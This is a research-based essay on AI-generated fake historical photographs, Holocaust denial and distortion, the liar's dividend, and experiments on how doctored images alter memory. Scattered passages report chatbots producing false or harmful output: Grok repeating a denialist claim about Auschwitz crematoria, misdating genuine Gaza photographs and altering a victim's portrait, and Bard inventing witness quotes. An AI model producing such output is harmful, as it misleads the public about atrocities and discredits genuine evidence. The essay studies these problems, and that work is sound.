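### Fakes as training data

A fake posted online today can become training data for a later model. If the caption gives a false date and place, the model learns to associate them with details the earlier generator invented. Its own pictures then resemble the fake, and when people post some of them, the next set of training data contains more such images.

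The effect should depend heavily on how many genuine photographs exist. If a training collection has *G* genuine and *F* fake pictures of a subject, the fake share is

*F* / (*G* + *F*)

Suppose 300 fakes of the Ravensbrück camp enter a collection that also has the 92 photographs from the SS album. The fakes would make up 300 of the 392 images, or about 77 percent. For an event with 10,000 genuine photographs, 300 fakes would make up only about 3 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since real collections contain many duplicates and omit many archive pictures. But they suggest that fakes are unlikely to distort much of what a model learns about Hiroshima, while what it learns about a small camp or an enslaved family could soon come mostly from images made by other models.

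Developers can limit the damage by filtering out pictures labelled or watermarked as synthetic and by keeping collections that predate the generators. Neither measure helps much with a fake that has lost its label or a subject that hardly appears in those collections.

There is good evidence for parts of this loop. Google's systems picked up the Tank Man selfie from a forum and displayed it as a picture of the real protester, and AI developers already take training images from Wikimedia Commons. Evidence that the loop has changed how a model depicts the past is much harder to find. Researchers saw mobile phones and headphones in generated pictures of earlier periods, but the many genuine photographs of modern life in the training data are enough to explain these. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, once with the fake historical pictures and once without, and compare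 what it produces for a poorly documented subject. No such experiment seems to have been published for historical photographs, and outsiders cannot easily run one on the leading commercial models because the companies keep their training data largely secret.

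## How fake photographs serve denial and revisionism

Fake photographs can serve denial in three ways, although their use is limited because no photograph can show that a massacre did not happen. A forger can illustrate a false account, for example by showing prisoners living comfortably in a camp. Deniers can point to exposed fakes and claim that genuine photographs are fake too. People who have no wish to deny anything can post so many fake sentimental scenes that viewers get a false idea of the crime. These sentimental scenes are well documented, but there are few known cases of photographs fabricated as proof, and much of what experts say about growing doubt over genuine photographs is still a prediction.

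Holocaust denial is the claim that the Holocaust did not take place. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper commissioned by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, defines distortion as "intentional efforts to excuse or minimize the impact of the Holocaust". The definition goes back to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. Because it requires intent, it excludes a page owner who, only to earn money, posts pictures that misrepresent Auschwitz. Historians still have to correct those pictures, so it makes sense to call unintended cases distortion too.

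### Pictures made as proof

In the late summer of 1944 the SS ordered prisoners in the Theresienstadt ghetto, north of Prague, to make a film about life there. The film shows a football match and a concert. The SS then deported the director, Kurt Gerron, and many of the people on screen to Auschwitz. An image generator can now produce similar scenes without anyone having to stage or film them.

Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, told AFP that people are already making images of "well-fed prisoners" to suggest that conditions in the camps weren't so bad. Lehn and Yvon, who report his comments, do not say who posted the images or how many there were. A prisoner's well-fed appearance is weak evidence of intent, because image generators tend to produce healthy, attractive people whatever the user wants. An investigator would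 need the caption or the account's other posts to show that somebody was trying to make the camps look mild.

UNESCO's warning is mostly hypothetical. Makhortykh writes that AI "might" alter pictures to show historical figures or survivors doing things they never did, and that someone "could" use this to fabricate testimony. Most of his examples involve text or voices rather than pictures. Somebody cloned the voice of the actor Emma Watson to read from *Mein Kampf*. In an app that let users chat with historical figures, a simulated Joseph Goebbels falsely claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. Google's chatbot Bard invented quotes from witnesses. The main example with pictures is a 2023 exhibition in Ashkelon, Israel, of AI-generated images of Holocaust victims. Critics objected that it modernised and beautified the victims, but nobody accused the organisers of denial.

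By 2026 there was much more material to study. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), published in May by a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, covers 307 AI-generated posts from five large platforms. The posts date from January 2025 to February 2026, nearly all from June 2025 onward, and had more than 30 million views. About 66, or 21.5 percent, concerned the Holocaust.

Mockery was the most common form of these Holocaust posts. Several were trailers for invented animated films in the style of Disney and Pixar, with Hitler as a playful hero. Others used the question of how long it would take to bake "6 million pizzas" as a coded claim that the number of murdered Jews is impossible. In one Instagram video, which had 162,300 likes, pizzeria workers were asked this question in a fake segment of the American breakfast show *Good Morning America*, while AI-generated presenters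 called historical facts "lies". The account that posted the video also sold antisemitic merchandise. Its roughly 17 posts, out of 307, drew almost 19 percent of all views.

The breakfast show is fabricated evidence of a sort, but it imitates present-day television, and nobody would mistake an animated trailer for a photograph from 1944. Deniers may find ridicule more effective than forged documents because a joke contains no precise claim for a historian to refute. Ridicule also survives moderation better. CyberWell found that platforms had removed 87 percent of posts calling for or justifying violence, while the posts that stayed online tended to rely on humour, code words and stereotypes.

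However, the study was unlikely to catch a good forgery. CyberWell's analysts searched for antisemitic keywords and identified AI content by platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws and captions that disclosed it. These methods would probably have missed a convincing, unlabelled fake picture of comfortable prisoners with a neutral caption. The results are good evidence that antisemites use AI to mock the Holocaust, but only weak evidence that they don't also forge old photographs.

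One fake in the study works as forged evidence, though about a recent crime. After a gun attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney in 2025, a Facebook post showed an AI-generated picture of one of the victims smiling while a woman seemed to paint blood on his face. The post included a screenshot meant to persuade readers that the picture was not AI-generated.

Nobody can photograph an event not happening, so this type of picture shows people faking the event instead. Jordan Rhone's joke pictures of a film crew staging the Moon landing work the same way. A forger could just as easily make a grainy photograph of Allied soldiers arranging bodies in a liberated camp. Viewers would find it hard to dismiss immediately, because Soviet cameramen did stage some of their scenes at Auschwitz.

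### Other states and other crimes

Governments faked visual evidence of atrocities long before AI. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, in western Russia. In early 1944, after the Red Army had retaken the area, Soviet officials planted papers on the bodies to make it look as if the Germans had shot them in 1941. A Soviet crew filmed the exhumation, and the footage of real bodies and graves became false evidence of German guilt.

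It is much less clear whether any government has used AI-generated photographs to deny the Armenian genocide, the Nanjing massacre, colonial killings or Soviet terror. UNESCO, CyberWell and the German memorials concentrate on the Holocaust or antisemitism, so their findings cannot be extended to these other subjects. The lack of well-known cases is not evidence that there are none.

Denial can also spread without pictures. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in French that the crematoria at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, an old denialist claim. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report that the answer went viral on X and caused outrage. Forged photographs may be rare in this field partly because they can only hint at a false account that text can state directly.

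### How an exposed fake discredits genuine photographs

When the first AI-generated portraits of Auschwitz victims appeared in 2025, Pawel Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial warned that such images could encourage Holocaust denial, according to JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims*. The portraits present the victims as real people, so they are more likely to encourage denial after somebody exposes them as fake, when a denier can ask what else the museums have got wrong.

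Deniers of the Soviet famine of 1932–33 have used mislabelled photographs to support their case. In 1935 newspapers owned by the American publisher William Randolph Hearst printed photographs of starving people in Ukraine, supposedly taken by a traveller called Thomas Walker. Hearst's editors wanted to expose the famine, but they were careless, and several of the photographs came from an earlier famine, in 1921–22. In 1987 the Canadian writer Douglas Tottle argued that the idea of a deliberate famine in Ukraine was a fraud spread by Nazis and the Hearst press, and the false captions were among his best evidence. Yet millions of people had starved to death, and an Austrian engineer, Alexander Wienerberger, had taken genuine photographs of the dying in Kharkiv in 1933.

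Even a few errors can undermine a historical exhibition. In 1999 a travelling exhibition about the crimes of the Wehrmacht closed after historians showed that some of its photographs had wrong captions. A few of the dead in them were victims of the Soviet secret police. A commission of historians found no forgeries, and fewer than 20 of the more than 1,400 photographs, or about 1.4 percent, did not belong in the exhibition. The organisers still needed two years to reopen it in a new form.

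Holocaust deniers take reasonable doubt about pictures on Facebook and apply it to photographs in archives. If a user sees 20 genuine photographs of concentration camps and 80 fakes, and cannot tell them apart, any one of them has only a 20 percent chance of being genuine, so the user is right to distrust an unfamiliar picture in the feed. But that figure applies only to pictures from that feed. A print in the Auschwitz museum is as reliable as it was before image generators existed, and historians also have documents, testimony and physical remains.

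Many people believe that fake photographs are already making the public doubt real evidence. The German memorials wrote in their open letter that users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents" (English version, Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, made the same point in DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025): "you stop believing the things that are real". Neither gave figures. Memorial staff talk to many visitors, so their impression deserves some weight, but it can't show whether AI has increased doubt.

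### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains when public awareness of convincing fakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Makhortykh thinks this advantage may do more for Holocaust denial than the fakes themselves. A denier could suggest that AI had produced the real recordings of a survivor's testimony, without having to forge any.

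In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how well it works for politicians to dismiss real scandals as fake, using five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the remarks on video and others read a transcript. Participants then saw either no response or a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story or video fake. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

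Participants rated whether they would support the politician, defend them, vote for them and give them money. The table shows how far the statements raised this combined score, in standard deviations, compared with no response:

| Politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
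| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of participants who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. The share was only 32 to 34 percent among those who also read a response calling the story fake.

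Claiming fakery also worked better than apologising and at least as well as a simple denial, so it is unclear how much the mention of fakery adds. Belief in the scandal did not fall consistently, and trust in the media generally did not fall. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain.

These results give archives some reassurance. Video mostly held up against the claim that it was fake, and one false claim did not make people distrust the media in general. But the participants were judging politicians, some of whom they already liked, and may have forgiven the remarks without doubting that they were made. The experiments included no old photographs, and they took place before most people had seen a realistic AI-generated video. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from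 22 to 8 percent, and blaming opponents had a measurable effect on video only in the later one. Schiff and colleagues mention the greater awareness of deepfakes as a possible explanation, along with the elections that had just taken place and differences between the two groups.

Another experiment is closer to the memorials' worry. In 2022 the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think genuine political videos were fake, and did not help them spot manipulated ones. If the same is true of historical photographs, museums that warn the public about AI fakes could increase doubt about their own collections. They would do better to pair each warning with a genuine photograph and an explanation of where it comes from.

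If a denier says that AI made a famous picture of Auschwitz, almost any library can disprove the claim with a book from 1980 that contains the same picture. A recent video of a politician has no such older copies, and neither does an album that a family finds in an attic today. Deniers can also make older accusations that don't involve AI, such as staging, retouching or a false caption. In a 2005 book, Higashinakano Shudo and two other Japanese revisionists concluded that none of 143 photographs that people had used as evidence of the Nanjing massacre was valid evidence.

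### Genuine photographs that people rejected

Politicians were dismissing photographs and reports of violence as fake before image generators existed. Schiff and colleagues recall that Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, spoke of "fake photos" when reporters asked him about police violence in Catalonia in 2017. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

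In October 2023, the Israeli government published photographs of the burnt bodies of infants after the Hamas attack of 7 October. A free online detector classified one of them as AI-generated, and people on social media shared the result as proof of a hoax. Hany Farid, an expert in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the picture and told 404 Media that he saw no sign of AI.

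Chatbots have caused similar confusion by assigning genuine photographs to the wrong war. In the summer of 2025, after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said there was no starvation in Gaza, the US senator Bernie Sanders shared two photographs of an emaciated child there. A user asked Grok what year they were from, it answered 2016, and others then claimed that the child was in Yemen. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* reports that a journalist took the pictures in Gaza that July. According to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*, Grok's answer of "Yemen, 2016" also led users to accuse the French newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for printing an AFP photograph of a starving Gazan child.

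Grok made a similar mistake about an Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food, which had appeared on front pages around the world. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) reports that DW found the chatbot had placed her in Iraq in 2014, and that people relied on this answer to reject the picture. Louis de Diesbach, who studies the ethics of technology, told AFP that a chatbot may name any country with famine when asked where such a picture comes from. It goes by the picture's appearance, and starving children look much the same everywhere.

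Grok did not call any of these photographs AI-generated, but a wrong date has much the same effect because it separates a photograph from the event it documents. The people who repeated Grok's answers may well have believed them, so genuine evidence can be discredited without anyone lying. Old photographs seem particularly likely to be misdated. Someone had already captioned pictures of the 1921–22 famine as showing a later one, and a chatbot trained on pages with those false captions may repeat them.

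There seems to be no well-documented case of people dismissing a particular genuine Holocaust photograph as AI-generated. Someone has probably done so in a comment thread, but fact-checkers rarely examine such remarks. For now, the belief that AI fakes are damaging trust in genuine Holocaust photographs depends on comparisons with politics and recent wars.

### Sentimental scenes from the camps

The evidence for unintentional distortion of the Holocaust is much stronger. Provereno concluded that the owners of the Facebook pages it investigated were apparently after money, and a page owner who wants clicks has good reason to choose hopeful stories over bleak ones. Possin found stories of unique events, such as a liberation or a secret act of kindness, in 56 of his 100 posts. Only 35 showed routine camp life, such as roll calls and forced labour. When captions mention a year, it is most often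 1945. The most common emojis include a dove, a sunrise and a loaf of bread.

Fifteen of the posts were set in Neuengamme, and between three and five of those showed grateful prisoners with their liberators. But the SS had emptied Neuengamme before the British arrived in early May 1945. It had forced thousands of the prisoners onto ships in the Bay of Lübeck, where most of them died when British aircraft attacked the ships by mistake. Unless these posts refer to one of the satellite camps, they replace one of the worst disasters in the camp's history with a joyful meeting that never took place.

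The striped uniforms in most of the posts mislead in a different way. The Nazis deported roughly 1.1 million Jews to Auschwitz, and the SS murdered most of them within hours of arrival. These victims never received a number or a uniform, or lived in the barracks. A viewer who pictures the Holocaust as life in a camp will overlook them, along with the huge number of Jews whom German units and their helpers shot near their homes in eastern Europe.

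The perpetrators appear in 41 of the posts but remain vague. In 36 percent of the videos at least one of them speaks, usually to shout a short order in German, and only 4 percent of the captions tell the story of a particular perpetrator. Prisoners speak English four times as often as German, presumably because the audience speaks English. The result resembles a war film in which nameless monsters commit the brutality and the Allies arrive at the end. Viewers learn nothing about the clerks, railway officials and neighbours who made the murders possible.

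This simplification began before AI. Makhortykh reports that between 60 and 80 percent of the top image results for "Holocaust" on search engines showed a single place, Auschwitz-Birkenau. Possin's sample is more varied and includes some little-known satellite camps, probably partly because he searched for Neuengamme. Search engines mostly narrowed the choice of existing pictures, whereas the Facebook pages add scenes that nobody photographed and that, in some cases, could not have happened.

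### Trivialising or romanticising

The memorials' open letter accuses the makers of AI content of "minimising and trivialising" history, in the English text on the Dachau memorial's website. But Possin, who worked for one of the memorials that signed it, concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust (German *verklären*) more than they play it down (*verharmlosen*).

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* quotes the same passage of the letter as "trivializing and kitschification". Kitsch is very close to what Possin found, so the memorials had apparently noticed the sentimentality too, though they listed it after the more serious charge.

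AI content that trivialises the Holocaust is easy to find. The jokes about pizzas that CyberWell documented are an obvious case. In June 2025 Grok added dreadlocks to the photograph of a Polish Jew murdered at Auschwitz (Notes from Poland, *Auschwitz museum criticises Musk's AI for adding dreadlocks to Holocaust victim*, 2025). The museum pointed out that such a photograph is sometimes the last one of a person. Someone who makes a portrait of an angelic girl on a tricycle shows no such contempt and wants viewers to cry for her.

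The difference matters in German criminal law, which punishes people who publicly approve of, deny or *verharmlosen* the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. A prosecutor could argue that the pizza jokes fit that description, but would struggle to argue the same about a story of prisoners who share their bread. The choice of words also affects the memorials' argument with the platforms. If the memorials describe all AI content as trivialising, Meta can point to its existing ban on Holocaust denial and leave the sentimental pictures online. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta reaffirmed that ban.

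The difference is smaller for the historical record. A picture can praise the victims and still make the crime look less terrible, and few of the posts Possin collected show anyone dead or badly injured. Someone who has seen a hundred rescues and embraces may conclude that prisoners with enough courage and friendship usually survived. That belief plays down the killing and wrongs the dead by suggesting that they lacked the courage or friendship that survivors had.

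The two errors call for different answers, though. If a visitor to a memorial thinks the camps were mild, a guide can cite the food rations and the number of deaths. Another visitor may know only stories of prisoners sharing bread. This did happen, and prisoners describe it in their memoirs, so the guide has to explain how seldom it was enough to keep anyone alive.

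## What false photographs do to memory and belief

A visitor who has scrolled past a hundred such pictures on Facebook can arrive at a memorial expecting stories of rescue and not remember a single post. Psychologists have a plausible account of how this happens, and have tested parts of it with doctored photographs since at least 2002. Their experiments show fairly consistently that a false picture can, within minutes, change what people say about a past event. There is much less evidence on how long the change lasts, and few of the experiments used historical pictures.

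### Losing track of the source

According to the source-monitoring framework, a leading theory of false memory, people infer where a memory came from when it comes to mind, rather than retrieving a reliable record of its origin. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) explain in *Face/Off* that people go by clues such as how vivid, detailed and plausible a scene seems. This usually works because memories of things people saw tend to be more detailed than memories of things they only imagined.

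A fake photograph supplies the kind of detail that people treat as a sign of real experience. Suppose someone sees an AI-generated picture of prisoners embracing British soldiers at Neuengamme, a meeting that never took place. A year later, they remember the embrace but not the name of the Facebook page or the small AI label. Because the scene is vivid and resembles pictures from other camps, they conclude that it came from a documentary or a history lesson.

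People process information more easily when they have seen it before, and they often mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Robert Nash, a psychologist at Aston University in Britain, reviews the evidence in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. In some experiments, repetition led people to accept statements they had initially known to be false. In others, people were more likely to believe a trivia claim when it appeared beside a related photograph, even though the photograph was not evidence for the claim.

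A label people remember should protect them if they are misled only because they forget the photograph's source. But if familiarity is enough to mislead them, the photograph can influence them even while they are looking at the label.

### The doctored protests

*Changing History* (Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus, 2007) reports the best-known experiments on public events. The experiments involved 299 people (UC Irvine, *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos*, 2007), including 187 students aged 19 to 39 at two Italian universities (teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*). The others were older adults.

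One photograph showed the lone man in front of the tanks in Beijing in 1989. In the altered version, the researchers added crowds along both sides of the road. The other showed a peaceful 2003 protest in Rome against the war in Iraq, to which they added riot police and a masked demonstrator. Participants saw original or altered pictures and then answered questions about the events.

Those who saw the altered Beijing picture estimated that more people had taken part. Those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less willing to join a future protest. The pictures affected both age groups. Nash counts statistically significant effects in 16 of the 27 tests, but this count does not measure how large the effects were.

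Whether this was memory is debatable. The students were 22 on average, so most had been small children in 1989 and knew the Beijing protest mainly from later pictures and stories. They had no reason to distrust the photograph, and they could sensibly infer a bigger crowd from it. This weakens the experiment as a test of personal memory but makes the result more relevant to history, since almost everyone alive knows Auschwitz only at second hand.

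A later experiment came closer to planting a memory. In 2013 Steven Frenda and colleagues showed people pictures of fabricated political events, including President Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Nearly half said they remembered the false event happening. People were more likely to say so if the event suited their politics. But Nash points out that some of these pictures were weak evidence of the events without their captions. One showed George W. Bush with a baseball star, and only the caption placed the meeting in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina.

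### A partial replication

Nash tried the method on British events in three experiments in 2013 and 2014. A graphic artist added protesters and police to photographs of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and Prince William's 2011 wedding. Some participants saw a convincing fake, and others saw one that was plainly false. The plainly false version of the torch relay carried the note "This image has been Photoshopped". For the wedding, the artist deliberately edited the photograph badly, adding a police motorcycle with no front wheel.

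Participants then estimated how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The table gives the median answers:

| Experiment | People | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious or disclosed fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torch relay | 203 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Wedding, first test | 174 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Wedding, second test | 212 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Across the three experiments, the convincing fakes raised the estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and the obvious ones by 0.50. One can turn such a figure *d* into a probability:

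*P* = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If one person at random saw the convincing fake and another saw the genuine photograph, the first would give the higher estimate about 69 percent of the time. For an obvious fake the figure is about 64 percent, and with no effect it would be 50.

Nash correctly concludes that making the fakery obvious did not reliably weaken its influence, but the experiments were too small to settle the question. The difference of 0.20 between the two kinds of fake has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.40, so making the fakery obvious may have done nothing or may have removed more than half of the effect.

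Most of the other effects that Sacchi and colleagues reported did not clearly replicate. Only 8 of Nash's 28 initial tests were significant. Estimates of arrests rose, but participants were no less willing to attend a similar event, and their own opinion of the wedding did not change. The photographs mainly affected beliefs about what they literally showed, in this case protesters. If this holds for other subjects, an altered S-21 portrait may lead viewers to believe that prisoners smiled, but not improve the viewers' opinion of the Khmer Rouge.

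The results also suggest that better image generators may not make each fake much more persuasive, since a fake showing a motorcycle without a wheel was nearly as persuasive as a careful forgery. The number of fakes people see could matter more than their quality.

### AI edits and moving pictures

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) directly tested how AI editing affects memory. Its 200 American participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw a second set, which differed between four groups of 50. In the groups with edited pictures, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. Participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling, and could say they were unsure.

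| What the group saw second | False memories out of 12 | Compared with originals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original photographs again | 2.3 | |
| AI-generated videos of the originals | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI-generated videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

The reported averages and spreads imply an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations for the edited photographs and about 1.2 for the videos made from them. People who saw those videos were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 among people who saw only unedited photographs. The 1.25-fold rise for videos of unedited photographs could be due to chance.

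This is good evidence of source confusion, because everyone had seen the true version minutes earlier. It is less clear that the edits overwrote existing memories. Someone who had never noticed whether the bride was smiling had only the second picture to go on, and the researchers counted any wrong answer as a false memory. The edits may often have filled gaps in memory instead, which should still concern historians because most people know little about the past.

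Four of the 12 edited pictures were documentary or archival, and they followed the same pattern as the rest. These four seem to be the closest thing to a test of AI-altered historical photographs, but they are too few to show whether such photographs are more or less misleading than others.

Fake images may be no better than text at producing false memories. Murphy and colleagues told 436 people about invented film remakes, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith, and illustrated some of them with deepfake clips, in which software had swapped the actors' faces. On average, 49 percent "remembered" a remake, a generous count that included anyone who said they had merely heard of the film. The clips were no more effective than a two-sentence description. For example, 39 percent remembered the *Matrix* remake after a clip and 45 percent after text alone. In an older experiment that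 Murphy and colleagues cite, a false written account of a childhood balloon ride produced false memories in 80 percent of people, compared with 50 percent for a doctored photograph. One possible reason is that readers have to imagine the scene and later mistake what they imagined for a memory.

The invented biographies on Facebook may do as much damage as the portraits above them, though the portraits get people to stop and read.

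### Warnings before and after

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a clear warning beforehand protects viewers. They made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In one experiment with 275 people, some read that this particular video was a deepfake, others read only that deepfakes exist, and others got no warning. The table shows how many judged the official guilty because of the video:

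| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine recording of an actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5 percent | 89.7 percent |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5 percent | 82.1 percent |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1 percent | 65.8 percent |

In a comparison group that heard noise covering the confession, the figure was 10.4 percent. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Among viewers who had read either warning and accepted that the video was fake, 44.7 percent still relied on it to find the official guilty.

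Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the official was a character in a story. Viewers may have assumed that a character who confesses is supposed to be guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky admit they cannot rule this out. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, using 1,250 people and a fake witness to a car crash. Their warning lowered judgements of guilt by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, but people who had read it still thought the accused was more likely to be guilty than people who had seen no video did. That story was also fictional, and it named no other suspect.

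Correcting a false image after people have seen it also works only partly. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored video to convince people that they had performed actions they had not, then told them the truth a few hours later. Participants' belief in the false events fell substantially, but many of the mental images remained and still felt like memories. So a museum guide can persuade visitors that a famous picture of a camp is fake, but they may still picture it whenever they think of the camp.

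None of these researchers compared the same warning before and after the same photograph, so it is unclear which timing works better. A label shown with a fake on Facebook at least reaches everyone who sees the post, while a later correction probably reaches only a few of them.

### Labels and the pictures without them

Labels on misleading AI images reduce belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real examples from social media in two experiments. Various labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer to about the 40th percentile. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief less (0.14) than "manipulated" did (0.27). Labels that mentioned only AI hardly changed how willing people were to like or share a post.

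Those experiments could not reveal side effects because every picture in them was fake and misleading. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) mixed AI-generated images with genuine photographs and paired each kind with both true and false claims. Their 1,354 participants, from the European Union and the United States, saw no labels, correct labels on the AI images, or labels that were sometimes wrong.

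| Post | Effect of labels on correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| False claim, AI-generated image | More |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer |
| False claim, genuine photograph | Fewer |
| True claim, genuine photograph | No clear change |

People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, as people recognised 84.9 percent of them when the images were labelled and 82.1 percent when they were not. Overall, though, people in the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance.

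The third row of the table should concern historians. A genuine photograph with a false caption, such as a picture of the 1921–22 famine presented as the later famine in Ukraine, needs no AI label. If readers take the missing label as a sign of truth, this older kind of deception becomes easier.

Labels on particular fakes seem to make people trust unlabelled pictures more, so the memorials' worry that fakes make people doubt genuine photographs may not hold in every case. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content. This added trust is fine when the unlabelled picture is a museum's photograph but dangerous when it is a fake that Meta has missed. More than half of the posts Possin collected had no label from Meta or the account.

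General warnings about deepfakes tend to make viewers doubt genuine videos too. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, viewers who were reminded that deepfakes exist were no more likely to identify the video as fake, but they relied on it less. The reminder also slightly weakened the influence of the genuine recording, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings altogether. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, nearly half of the viewers who were told that at least one of five videos was fake labelled more than one as fake, though the phrase "at least one" suggested there could be more.

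People sometimes doubt real photographs even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterwards, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who believed the picture was AI-generated rated the news outlet lower, even when they were wrong. A label on the AI image did little to correct such mistakes. Most of these experiments concern current news, and nobody seems to have repeated them with archival photographs.

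### People who alter their own photographs

The researchers in the experiments so far assumed that participants wanted to know what was true. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, studied people who changed their own pictures on purpose. Twelve adults in Australia each brought photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier, edited them with an AI model and talked about the results. They cared less about accuracy than about whether a picture matched how the event had felt, a quality the researchers call "felt memory".

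The participants were happy to change the surroundings but regarded edits that affected a person's identity, above all the face, as unacceptable. They edited the older photographs slightly more. A sample of twelve is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and the researchers' questions, such as whether a change would "better reflect how you felt", encouraged editing. Still, the study shows that some people value an altered picture even though they know it is false, so labelling it as false would tell them nothing new.

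Editing a photograph's surroundings may be less safe than these participants assumed. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, still-image edits to the environment raised the rate of false memories from 9.5 to 24.8 percent, a factor of 2.6. Edits to people raised it from 19.0 to 41.8 percent, a factor of 2.2. The background also tends to hold evidence that nobody meant to record, like the jeweller's sign in Petrograd.

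The person who edits a private photograph knows about the change, at least for a while. A grandchild who inherits the file does not know about it and has no memory of the day to compare the picture with, so a harmless picture becomes a false historical source without anyone having lied.

### From one person's memory to a society's

Collective memory is the shared picture of the past that a group holds and passes on. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI-edited pictures of protests could gradually change it, but they tested each person's memory only once, a few minutes after the person saw the second picture. No published experiment seems to have measured such a change in a whole group.

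A laboratory effect can almost vanish in a population. The AI-edited photographs raised the share of false answers by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose that 5 percent of a country's adults see a particular altered picture and, generously, that the full effect lasts. The national average then rises by

0.05 × 12.5 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

A pollster would need about 60,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small from a starting level of 19 percent. Some people who had seen the fake would also learn the truth from teachers, books and genuine photographs.

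This calculation could equally be too low. It is based on people seeing the picture once and never telling anyone about it. But Facebook pages keep posting the same scenes, and a teacher who picks up a false detail can pass it on to every class. The film image of the burning Reichstag had decades to influence viewers, but even in that case Kötzing could not prove that it did.

A convincing study would have to randomise whole regions, because people in the same region share schools, newspapers and conversations. Exposing some regions to large numbers of fake Holocaust pictures would be unethical, but a platform could remove or demote such pictures in a random half of the regions first and in the others later. Meta could have done this with its new limits on unlabelled AI images by introducing them in stages.

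Researchers would survey every region before the change and again after one, three and five years. They would first ask people to describe an event in their own words, since a specific question can suggest an answer. Then they would ask about false details common in the fakes, such as a joyful liberation at Neuengamme, and about common errors that the fakes do not contain. If the fakes cause false beliefs, only the errors they show should become rarer where the platform removed the fakes.

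The most informative respondents would be people who do not use Facebook. If they also made fewer of those errors in the regions without the fakes, the false details must have been reaching non-users through other people. Measuring this would take many regions, because even 10,000 interviews in two regions would compare only two cases.

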